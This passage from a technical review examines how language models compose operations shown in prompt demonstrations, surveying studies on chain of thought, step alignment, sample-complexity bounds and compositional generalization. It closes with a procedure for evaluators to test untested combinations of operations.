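| Swap | `Step1: ???, Step2: Sad Less #, Step3: Less Sad` | `Step1: Sad Less #, Step2: Less Sad, Step3: ???` |

The composite demonstrations would stay the same. If alignment produces the gain, accuracy should drop with the misaligned demonstrations. If accuracy hardly changes, the gain probably comes from the numbering or the common layout.

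### Reasoning without demonstrated steps

Chain of thought seems less useful when the demonstrations contain only inputs and outputs. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets that require inferring a rule from input-output pairs. Telling the models to reason first lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points compared with answering directly. On two datasets, the gap widened as they increased the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15.

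Reasoning lowered accuracy partly because it separated the demonstrations from the answer. When the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When the researchers moved the models' own reasoning to the start of the prompt, before the demonstrations, accuracy rose substantially, though not to the level of direct answers.

The models were also worse at inferring a rule than at applying one. On a dataset that, like the running prompt, uses made-up commands, chain of thought produced the right answer 16.7% of the time, but the models both inferred and applied the rule correctly only 5.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models partly rely on the same unwritten processing they use when they answer directly. A correct answer after written steps therefore does not prove that the steps produced it.

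Liu and colleagues' composite demonstrations include the intermediate result, so their models didn't have to work out how to split up the task. This may be why plain chain of thought helped more often in their experiment. The models Zheng and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are also much less capable than those of December 2026.

### How many demonstrations a learner needs

Liu and colleagues also analyse mathematically what a learner could achieve with different kinds of demonstrations. The error bound discussed earlier, their Proposition 1, covers a learner that has only composite demonstrations without intermediate results. With T steps and |H| possible operations for each, there are |H|^T possible sequences. The learner picks any sequence that fits all k_c demonstrations. A sequence that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits them all with probability at most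 (1 − ε)^k_c, so the chance that any such sequence survives is at most

|H|^T · (1 − ε)^k_c ≤ |H|^T · e^(−ε·k_c).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, gives the bound ε = (T·ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / k_c.

With eight possible operations, two steps and 95% confidence, the numerator is 2 × 2.08 + 3.00 = 7.15. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes 7.15 / 0.1, or about 72 composite demonstrations. With four steps, it takes 114. Real models can work with far fewer because they start out assigning much higher probability to some operations than to others. Llama 2 70B scored 80.8% with only two composite demonstrations, though it was also given 60 simple ones.

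Proposition 2 is the earlier result that a learner must do badly on some tasks if it treats simple and composite demonstrations as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues also assume that the learner's expected error is no larger on the composite task than on any simple task. The size of the error depends on Δ, the smallest share of inputs on which any two simple operations give different outputs.

The proof relies on the fact that wherever two operations disagree, any single function must be wrong about at least one of them. Its errors on the two operations therefore add up to at least Δ. Averaging over pairs of operations, Liu and colleagues arrive at a lower bound of

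Δ·(T − 1) / (T + 1).

One line of this calculation seems to count each pair's errors twice. Correcting it halves the bound to

Δ·(T − 1) / (2(T + 1)),

which for two operations is Δ/6 instead of Δ/3. The error is still proportional to Δ, so the proposition holds.

A shorter argument gives a better bound. The learner treats all the groups alike, so any simple task could replace the composite one. The assumption about the learner's errors then implies that they are equal on every task. Two equal errors that add up to at least Δ must each be at least Δ/2, for any number of steps. The published bound of Δ/3 for two operations is therefore correct, though the printed proof doesn't establish it.

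Proposition 2 doesn't explain why models fail when the operators are visible, as they are in the running prompt. Its proof uses the same distribution of inputs for every task, which amounts to removing the operators. `Dry Lie` could then lead to `Wet Stand` in one demonstration and `Lie Dry` in another, and no single function would fit both. When the operators are present, one function can fit all the demonstrations by taking opposites when there is an asterisk and swapping when there is a hash sign. A learner that pooled all the demonstrations could still find this function.

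Theorem 1 covers a learner with step alignment, which knows the step that each simple demonstration shows and also sees the intermediate results in the composite ones. Suppose that any two operations disagree on more than a share ε₀ of inputs. The learner then recovers the whole composite function with probability at least 1 − δ if, for every step t,

max(k_c, k_t) ≥ (1/ε₀)·(ln|H| + ln(T/δ)),

where k_t is the number of simple demonstrations of that step. The main text and the proof have the constant 1/ε₀, but the appendix restates the theorem with 2/ε₀. This doubles the requirement without changing how it grows with T.

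The number of steps now appears only inside a logarithm, because the learner can identify each operation separately. With eight operations and two steps, it chooses among eight candidates twice instead of among 64 pairs. *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (2023) had already argued that intermediate steps reduce the number of demonstrations a transformer needs for this sort of reason. Here is how the requirements compare for eight operations, 95% confidence and a value of 10% for both ε and ε₀:

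| Steps | Composite demonstrations only | With step alignment, constant 1/ε₀ | With step alignment, constant 2/ε₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 58 | 116 |
| 10 | 238 | 74 | 148 |

The guarantees differ slightly, since the first column allows an error of up to 10% and the others require the exact function. For two steps, the logarithm gives little reduction, and with the larger constant it gives none. For the running prompt, it matters more that simple demonstrations now count. With 30 of them per operation, the theorem's condition holds if the operations disagree on at least 19% of inputs, or 38% with the larger constant. Opposites and swapping disagree on almost every pair of words, so they meet both thresholds.

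The condition can hold even when k_c is zero, because a learner that already knows the order of the steps needs no composite demonstrations. The theorem therefore assumes that much of what makes composition hard for these models is already solved. It also suggests testing models with k_c = 0, where a model that answered correctly could not have copied the combination from a composite demonstration. Liu and colleagues left this case out because they considered their method meaningless without composite demonstrations, but the `???` entries alone show that opposites come first and swapping second.

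Knowing the steps also helps little if the model can't perform them. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) proves that a chain's error is bounded by a weighted sum of the errors on its steps. Chain of thought should therefore help when the model has learned the steps well and the demonstrations identify each step clearly. In later work on tasks absent from pretraining, Tong and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model to add six-digit numbers, then having it add seven-digit numbers by following a plan. When the plan itself included seven-digit additions, which the model couldn't do reliably, the model did worse than when it answered directly.

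This limits how much step alignment can help with the running prompt. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 70B matched the answer key on only 65% of opposites, so even perfect alignment would probably not bring it close to 100% on opposites plus swapping.

### When basic skills help

The benefit that Chen and colleagues found from putting basic skills in the prompt seems to contradict the harm from simple demonstrations. Their prompts begin with a short list of named skills, each with a description and a small example. A few worked problems follow, in which each step names the skill it uses. For the running prompt, an equivalent might be:

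- **Skill `<opposites>`:** Replace each word after `*` with its opposite. For example, `* Dry Lie` becomes `Wet Stand`.
- **Skill `<swap>`:** Exchange the two words before `#`. For example, `Sad Less #` becomes `Less Sad`.
- **Worked problem:** `* Eager Proud #`. Using the skill `<opposites>`, this becomes `Listless Humble #`. Using the skill `<swap>`, it becomes `Humble Listless`.

A difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both groups tested Llama 65B. Chen and colleagues gave it worked problems with at most two words or three-digit numbers and then tested it on longer ones. These are its accuracies, in percent:

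| Prompt | Last letters of 12 words | Adding two five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved problems | 0 | 10 |
| Four problems with chain of thought | 20 | 12 |
| Skills and two worked problems | 36 | 52 |

Chen and colleagues' task differs from the experiments with `*` and `#`. It mainly tested whether a model could apply a demonstrated procedure to longer inputs, so the worked problems already showed how to combine the skills. The skills also have familiar English names and descriptions, whereas the models given `*` and `#` had to infer what each symbol meant.

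To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Chen and colleagues removed the skills and the links to them separately. The task was to choose numbers from a list of eight so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skills, with links from each step | 98% |
| Links kept, list of skills removed | 94% |
| List of skills kept, links removed | 82% |
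| Chain of thought only | 72% |

The paper names the model as ChatGPT, but it was probably GPT-4. The scores of 72% and 98% match GPT-4's on the same task elsewhere in the paper, where ChatGPT scored 55.5% and 92%. Many of the paper's scores on this task end in half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test problems. With that many problems, the 16-point drop without links is far larger than chance would explain, but the 4-point drop without the list of skills is only about twice its standard error.

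This supports step alignment as part of the explanation, because the links serve much the same purpose as the numbered entries in the expanded chain of thought. But alignment can't be the whole explanation, since even without links, the list of skills raised accuracy from 72% to 82%, whereas unaligned simple demonstrations usually lowered it in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

A likely reason is that a skill such as "add two numbers" doesn't look like a complete answer to the question about the list, so the model is unlikely to stop after performing it instead of following the worked problems. But `* Dry Lie` looks like most of the query `* Rich Humble #`, and treating the query the same way produces a complete but wrong answer. Each prompt also contained only a few skills, compared with up to 60 simple demonstrations.

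The running prompt could test these explanations separately. An experimenter would present the two operations either as solved pairs or as named skills, and write the worked problems with or without links to those operations. The number of examples of each operation would vary in all four conditions. If alignment explains the harm, adding links should remove it whether the operations appear as pairs or as skills. If competition explains the harm, turning the pairs into skills should remove most of it even without links. Xu and colleagues found that adding verbal explanations had little effect on open models, but they kept the solved pairs in the prompt.

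The order of the prompt can also help a model match demonstrations to steps, as it did for the small transformers that Lee and colleagues trained on a fixed layout. They could decode the intermediate result from the models' vectors at the first composite query, mainly in the fifth and sixth of eight layers. This is consistent with the models computing one step and then the next, although decoding alone doesn't show that they use the intermediate result.

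### Teaching the links in training

Ordinary text sometimes contains links of this kind. Liu and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "by the Pythagorean Theorem" works like a step label, and suggest adding more such annotations to training data. Chen and colleagues had already tried something similar. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on solutions to school mathematics problems and tested them on harder competition problems:

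| Model | Before fine-tuning | Solutions with chain of thought | Solutions that also name skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.9% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.5% | 14.1% | 18.5% |

Naming the skills helped at every size, though the scores stayed low. Current systems do far better on such problems, so the comparison between the two kinds of training data is more informative than the scores.

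Some newer models can combine definitions from a prompt without explicit links. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that define word endings, such as "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many". One demonstration turns "big one zud" into "zud-or-um", and the query is "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest demonstration gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since the older Pythia 12B copied, while the smaller Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B combined the definitions.

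Yang and colleagues also tried to get models that copy answers from demonstrations to compose them instead. In a model with 360 million weights, they penalised ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the correct word. Training on synthetic documents that contain definitions of endings, followed by questions about combining them, did work. Removing the influence of a similar demonstration was therefore not enough, and the model also had to learn to build the answer from its parts.

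## Deciding how far to trust a model on untested combinations

Nobody can test every combination of operations that people might ask a model to perform. Eight operations give 56 ordered pairs and 336 ordered triples, even if no operation is used twice. An evaluator therefore has to test the individual operations and a few combinations, then estimate how the model will do on the rest. The obvious estimate, the product of the individual operations' success rates, can be badly wrong.

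### Why success rates don't multiply

If a model gets operation A right with probability p_A and operation B right with probability p_B, multiplying gives p_A · p_B for both. This assumes that mistakes on the two operations are independent, and also that the model always attempts both. The second assumption causes more trouble here. Dropping it adds a factor r for how well the model combines operations that it can perform separately:

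P(both right) = r · p_A · p_B.

Llama 2 70B scored 100% on capitalising and on swapping separately, which predicts 100% for the combination. But it scored only 37% when it had to do both after simple demonstrations, so r, the ratio of actual to predicted accuracy, was 0.37. The same model had an r of about 0.98 for capitalising and adding one, and 0 for opposites and swapping. An evaluator therefore can't assume that r for one pair of operations holds for others.

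Barman and colleagues found a similar gap in simple arithmetic. They wrote 50 rules that combine one to five operations, such as adding, doubling and squaring, and used each in 20 problems with inputs from 1 to 9. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.6% of the individual calculations right when they were given separately. Multiplying that accuracy across steps predicts about 98% even for rules with five operations, but the model got only 27.5% of the problems right when it had to give the final answer immediately. A fifth of the problems involve just one operation, so if Llama solved nearly all of those, it solved only about 10% of the rest.

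Writing down the intermediate results accounted for most of the difference. With the same numbered procedure in the prompt, Llama's score rose to 97.2% when the model also had to write out each result. It fell to 84.6% when the prompt described the rule in a paragraph and left the model to work out the steps. Qwen3 8B did better with the paragraph, scoring 98.7% compared with 83.9% with numbered steps. The test's format would therefore determine which model ranked higher.

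The results changed again when letters replaced the numbers, so that the answer was a formula. Llama scored 83.8% when it answered immediately and only 72.9% when it wrote out the numbered steps. Intermediate steps often help, but an evaluator should check that they help with the task in question.

### A missing step can leave a normal-looking answer

When a model performs only one of two requested operations, the mistake is easy to miss because the result usually looks finished. For the input `* Rich Humble #`, the output `Poor Proud` is two ordinary words in the expected format, each the opposite of an input word. To notice the mistake, a reader has to remember that the hash sign calls for a swap and compare the output with the input. GPT-4's answer `sports * pie *` was easier to catch because it still contained asterisks.

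Some omissions, such as a failure to capitalise, are visible in the output alone. But a missing swap can't be detected that way, because `Poor Proud` would be the right answer to `* Humble Rich #`. Everyday requests have the same problem. If someone asks a model to sort a list of 500 customers by name and remove those who have closed their accounts, and the model only sorts the list, they probably won't notice the mistake from a glance at the first page.

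Asking the model again may not help. If it leaves out the swap because of how it processes the prompt, it may do so every time, and several identical answers would make the wrong answer look more reliable. Checking for each operation separately is better. In a test, the evaluator can sort the wrong answers by operation, as Liu and colleagues did. In ordinary use there may be no answer key, but a program can check, for example, whether any closed accounts remain on the list.

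### Training on some combinations and testing on others

Small models let researchers control exactly which combinations appear in training. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, used inputs of five symbols followed by six data tokens. The symbols are operators like `*` and `#`, except that the model learns their meanings through training instead of from demonstrations. Each operation used a fixed lookup table to replace every data token with another. At each of the five positions, the symbol could specify one of four operations or no change, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

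| Training data | Format of the answer | Result across the 3,125 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations only | Every step written out | No general ability to combine them |
| 30 to 100 combinations | Every step written out | Almost perfect |
| 2,000 combinations | Final result only | Failure on new combinations |

Ramesh and colleagues explain the last result by the order of a transformer's layers. To answer directly, the model has to perform all the operations in a single pass. If it performs F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can apply F and then G, but the reverse order would need another copy of F after G. Writing out each step lets the model go through all its layers again, so it can reuse the same copy of F.

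In a one-layer model that wrote out its steps, attention at each step went mainly to the operator for that step and to the token it should change. The feed-forward layers in these models, which process each token separately, then seemed to carry out the operation. This is close to how a model that follows rules should handle an asterisk.

The models generalized much less well to new orderings. When each operation always appeared in the same position during training, they failed on combinations that put operations in other positions. Allowing any operation in any position gives 21⁵, or about four million, combinations. None of the training sets that Ramesh and colleagues compared led to perfect performance on all of them.

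Direct answers did work when a lookup table, which changes the tokens, was paired with an operation that rearranges them. After training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs, the model could handle them all. Opposites and swapping also pair a change of words with a change of positions, yet all nine models that Xu and colleagues tested scored 0% on that pair after simple demonstrations. A type of combination that is easy to learn from hundreds of training combinations can still be very hard to work out from a prompt.

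### When a new combination isn't really new

A test can overestimate a model's ability to compose operations if its "new" combinations differ from the ones the model has practised only in their symbols. For example, taking opposites and swapping give the same result in either order, so a model that has practised one order could pass a test on the other without composing anything.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained small transformers on 80% of the combinations of six random lookup tables and tested them on the rest. Models that answered directly got none of the new combinations right, whether these had two operations or six. When the researchers padded every combination with a symbol that does nothing, accuracy became nearly perfect. "A, nothing, B" computes the same function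 as "nothing, A, B", so a random split will often put one in the training data and the other in the test.

They also used operations on strings, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, and varied how many test combinations had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was 4% when none did and 70% when all did. Two combinations counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs, so the 4% comes from a strict test of novelty. When they required a match on at least 95% of inputs, the test set meant to contain only new combinations still included many that were similar to training ones, and accuracy on it was 84%.

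Pruthi and colleagues think equivalent combinations also inflated some earlier scores for direct answers, as did averages that included combinations from training. With 2,000 of the 3,125 combinations in the training data, a model that had only memorised those would still average at least 64%.

They conclude that models trained to answer directly fail whenever a combination amounts to a new function, but this is too broad. The model of Ramesh and colleagues learned to handle all 625 pairs of a lookup table and a rearrangement, and each pair is a different function. Rearranging a string of identical tokens doesn't change it, so we can identify the lookup table from the outputs for such strings. We can then identify the rearrangement from the output for a string of different tokens.

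A second exception comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They used four operators: `a` adds 5, `b` adds 1, `c` subtracts 2 and `d` subtracts 8, so the input `23 a b` gives 29. They trained GPT-2-style models on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and held out `c d` and `d c`. Only these two pairs subtract 10, so both had to be held out for the test to require a new function.

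The outcome depended on two settings that a user of the finished model would never see. One is weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. The other is the size of the random weights before training, which have a standard deviation of

d^(−γ),

where d is the number of inputs to a layer. If d is 100, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 shrinks the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.025. These are the patterns that Zhang and colleagues found as they raised γ with a fixed, small weight decay:

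| Initial weights | Familiar pairs, new inputs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Poor | Poor |
| Medium | Good | Poor |
| Small | Good | Good |

The models with medium initial weights should worry an evaluator most, because they would pass any test built from familiar pairs but failed on the held-out pairs. Zhang and colleagues blocked information about the second operator and compared the models' outputs for inputs with the same intermediate result, such as `23 a` and `27 b`, which both give 28. The outputs were similar in the models that solved the held-out pairs but had little in common in the models that failed. This suggests that the successful models computed the first step separately.

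The difference also appeared on COGS, a benchmark of English sentences. With 20,000 training items, models with small and large initial weights both scored over 99% on familiar sentence patterns but differed considerably on new ones. The arithmetic result is harder to generalise from, because all four operations are additions or subtractions. A model that represents numbers in order only has to add two shifts together, whereas random lookup tables have no such regularity.

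### What a model can reach by substitution

*The Coverage Principle*, by Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), describes how far a learner can get by finding parts of inputs that are interchangeable. Suppose that each input has three symbols, and that the first two jointly determine an intermediate result:

| Input | Output | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| A B X | 7 | Yes |
| C D X | 7 | Yes |
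| A B Y | 4 | Yes |
| C D Y | 4 | No, but substitution predicts it |
| E F Y | Unknown | No, and E F never appears |

A B and C D gave the same output before X, so the learner can guess that they will also do so before Y. The coverage of a training set is every input that the learner can reach through a chain of such substitutions. The coverage principle is that, if the learner has no other way to generalise, the training data do not constrain its answers outside that coverage.

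Chang and colleagues tested it on two-step tasks with random functions,

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

so that a model could not rely on regularities such as those of addition. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training items, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at the chance level of 2%, however long training went on. Inside it, the model learned an input faster when more training items supported the necessary substitution. Having seen A B and C D agree once was often not enough.

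The revised version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), proves how quickly the need for data grows. If a learner must see two parts agree in s different contexts before it treats them as interchangeable, then mastering all combinations of familiar steps takes roughly

n^(2.5 − 0.5/s)

training items for n symbols. The exponent is 2 for s = 1 and approaches 2.5 as s grows. In the experiments it was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols meant using about 4.8 times as much data. Models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights had similar exponents, which suggests that a larger model of this kind would not avoid the problem.

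Writing out the intermediate results reduced the data needed. For three-step tasks the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required 3.4 times as much data instead of 6 times. It helped less when one symbol affected two steps, much as a customer's country might affect both the discount on an order and the tax added afterward. Two orders with the same discounted price could then be taxed differently if the customers were in different countries. Without written steps, a model trained on most of the possible combinations reached 96% on a task with a shared symbol only after 36,000 passes through the data.

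Substitution is one of three routes to generalisation that Chang and colleagues distinguish, in a classification they present as preliminary. Another is to use a general property of an operation, such as the fact that the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter. The third is a shared operator, where "operator" means the operation itself rather than its symbol. For example, a model that has learned to add one at the first step reuses the same computation at the second.

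The coverage principle is about training data, but similar reasoning applies to a prompt. `* Dry Lie` and `Sad Less #` don't show that any two parts are interchangeable, so substitution alone can't produce an answer to `* Rich Humble #`. Without a composite demonstration, answering requires assuming that the operations compose, and a model that has only learned to match patterns has no basis for that assumption.

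### Practising the parts or the whole task

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model thoroughly on individual skills prepares it to combine them. The training used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model whenever its final answer was correct. One version of Qwen3 4B practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practised whole sequences of insertions and deletions and had to give the final list. Both trained for the same number of steps on short problems and were then tested on problems up to three times as long.

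Training on single operations made the model better at them but gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved both. He and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The contrast was greatest in building a segment tree, which involves repeatedly halving a list and then merging summaries of the parts. All versions were nearly perfect at the separate skills, but the score of the version trained only on those skills soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as the lists grew longer.

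A sequence contains several operations, so the version trained on sequences got more practice from each problem, which may account for some of its advantage. The extra practice can't explain the segment-tree result, though, because the models in that experiment could already perform the separate skills.

He and colleagues also prove a limit on what good parts can guarantee. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-operation problems. Under their assumptions, the chance that it fails the whole task is at most C·ε, with

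C = the largest value of n(c) / q(c).

Here c is a situation in which the model has to choose and perform an operation, n(c) is how often it comes up on average during a correct run of the whole task, and q(c) is its share of the single-operation problems. C is large if the whole task often leads to situations that are rare in the single-operation problems.

Suppose that a model fails 10% of the time when its input is the result of an earlier operation, and never fails otherwise. If only 1% of the single-operation problems have such an input, the model scores 99.9% on them. For a ten-step task in which five steps have such inputs, C is 5 / 0.01 = 500, so the bound on its failure rate is 500 × 0.1% = 50%. If the errors are independent, the actual rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

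There is no guarantee at all if a situation never occurs in the tests of the parts. He and colleagues cite tasks where more than one operation is available at once. `* Rich Humble #` is similar because it calls for two operations at once, which a simple query never does. A model can therefore score perfectly on `* Hot Tall` and `Hot Tall #` and still fail completely on the combination.

It is safer to infer how well a model does a single step from its score on the combination than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, the model can't fail that step more often than it fails the whole task. A high score on the combination is then good evidence that the model does the first step reliably, at least on the tested inputs.

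In a small trial with requests to call software tools, He and colleagues again found that training on single calls transferred poorly to requests for several calls, while training on several calls helped with both kinds of request. They trained each version on 300 requests, tested it on another 300, and consider the result preliminary.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A correct answer to a combination is better evidence than correct answers to its parts, but it still doesn't show that the model followed the rule. Barman and colleagues checked this with 500 geometry questions that stated a rule, such as how to test whether three points lie on one line, and asked for a calculation followed by yes or no. They then examined the calculation behind every correct answer:

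| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with a sound calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |

With only two possible answers, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so many unsound calculations could still end in the right answer. Qwen3 32B did well by this standard, but it did badly when Barman and colleagues gave it a procedure for adding long numbers digit by digit. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. In one case its written steps led to 100000, but it gave the correct sum, 96460. It presumably found the answer another way while writing steps that only resembled the procedure.

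That other method became less reliable as the numbers grew. When the numbers had 35 digits, the model got only 39% of the sums right, although the procedure was the same. An evaluator who had looked only at short sums would have had good reason to trust the model's answers to those, but not to expect the same accuracy on longer ones.

Two models with similar scores can also differ in how well they apply a rule to new inputs. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% on 214 school mathematics problems. When Barman and colleagues had each model write a general formula for a similar problem and apply it to the numbers in the original ones, the scores were 86.9% and 72.0%. With numbers enlarged to as many as 13 digits, the scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%, even though the formulas were just as simple. The models answered without Qwen's extended reasoning or a calculator, so these scores may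 be of little use in predicting how a system with both would perform.

### When an untested combination is likely to work

A model is most likely to handle an untested combination correctly when it writes out intermediate results and each operation works reliably on the kind of input the previous one produces. It also helps if the operations act on separate parts of the input, as in `684 cat`, or if the model has already succeeded with each operation in the same position and next to similar ones. Pruthi and colleagues found that even models trained to write out their steps became less accurate as operations moved to positions where they were rarer in training.

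People outside the company that trained a commercial model usually don't know which combinations of operations appeared in its training data. But before relying on operation A followed by operation B, they can test A followed by several other operations, and B preceded by several others. If these all work, A followed by B probably will too, unless the two interact in some special way.

More caution is appropriate when the model has to answer immediately, when a familiar symbol has a new meaning, or when the result of one operation already looks like a complete answer. In those cases, it makes sense to test the exact combination, or to run the operations as separate requests and check each result. Separate requests take longer, but the model no longer has to detect that one query calls for two operations.

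### Where the strongest models stand

The models in these experiments have at most 70 billion weights, and many are tiny. The leading systems of December 2026 are far more capable and can reason at length before they answer, which is when even small models composed best. They could probably solve `* Rich Humble #` easily. But Liu and colleagues ran their operator replacement only on older open models, so their results don't show whether current systems depend on operators in the same way.

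A strong model can be right most of the time without being consistent. If it has a 97% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, it will get all five right only about 86% of the time, so a single attempt can miss occasional errors. Consistent answers don't show that a model is composing the operations, because a model that always left out one operation, such as a swap, would also be consistent.

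### A procedure for evaluators

The following steps use the running prompt, but they work for any task in which the evaluator can determine the right answer.

1. Test each operation alone, with demonstrations of both in the prompt, so that the model has to use the operator to choose. Include inputs that the other operation would produce, such as `Poor Proud #`.
2. Test combinations drawn at random from those that users are likely to request, and sort the wrong answers by which operation is missing. If 59 randomly drawn combinations all pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the whole pool would pass the same test, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.
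3. Rename the operators throughout the prompt, for example by writing `% Rich Humble @`. The answer should still be Proud Poor.
4. Change the content. First use different words in the demonstrations and keep the operations, which should leave the answer unchanged. Then change what an operator does in all the demonstrations. If `*` now capitalises, `* Rich Humble #` should give `HUMBLE RICH`.
5. Run each query several times in each version, and record how often the model is right every time as well as how often it is right on a single try.
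6. Report the lowest score for any combination or version beside the average. On seven of the combinations that Xu and colleagues tested after simple demonstrations, Llama 2 70B averaged 46%, but its scores ranged from 0% to 97%.

When an evaluator tests many combinations, the lowest score will be too low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 combinations, and the evaluator tests each with 100 queries, the lowest score will typically be about 84%. The evaluator should therefore retest the lowest-scoring combination with new queries and report both scores.
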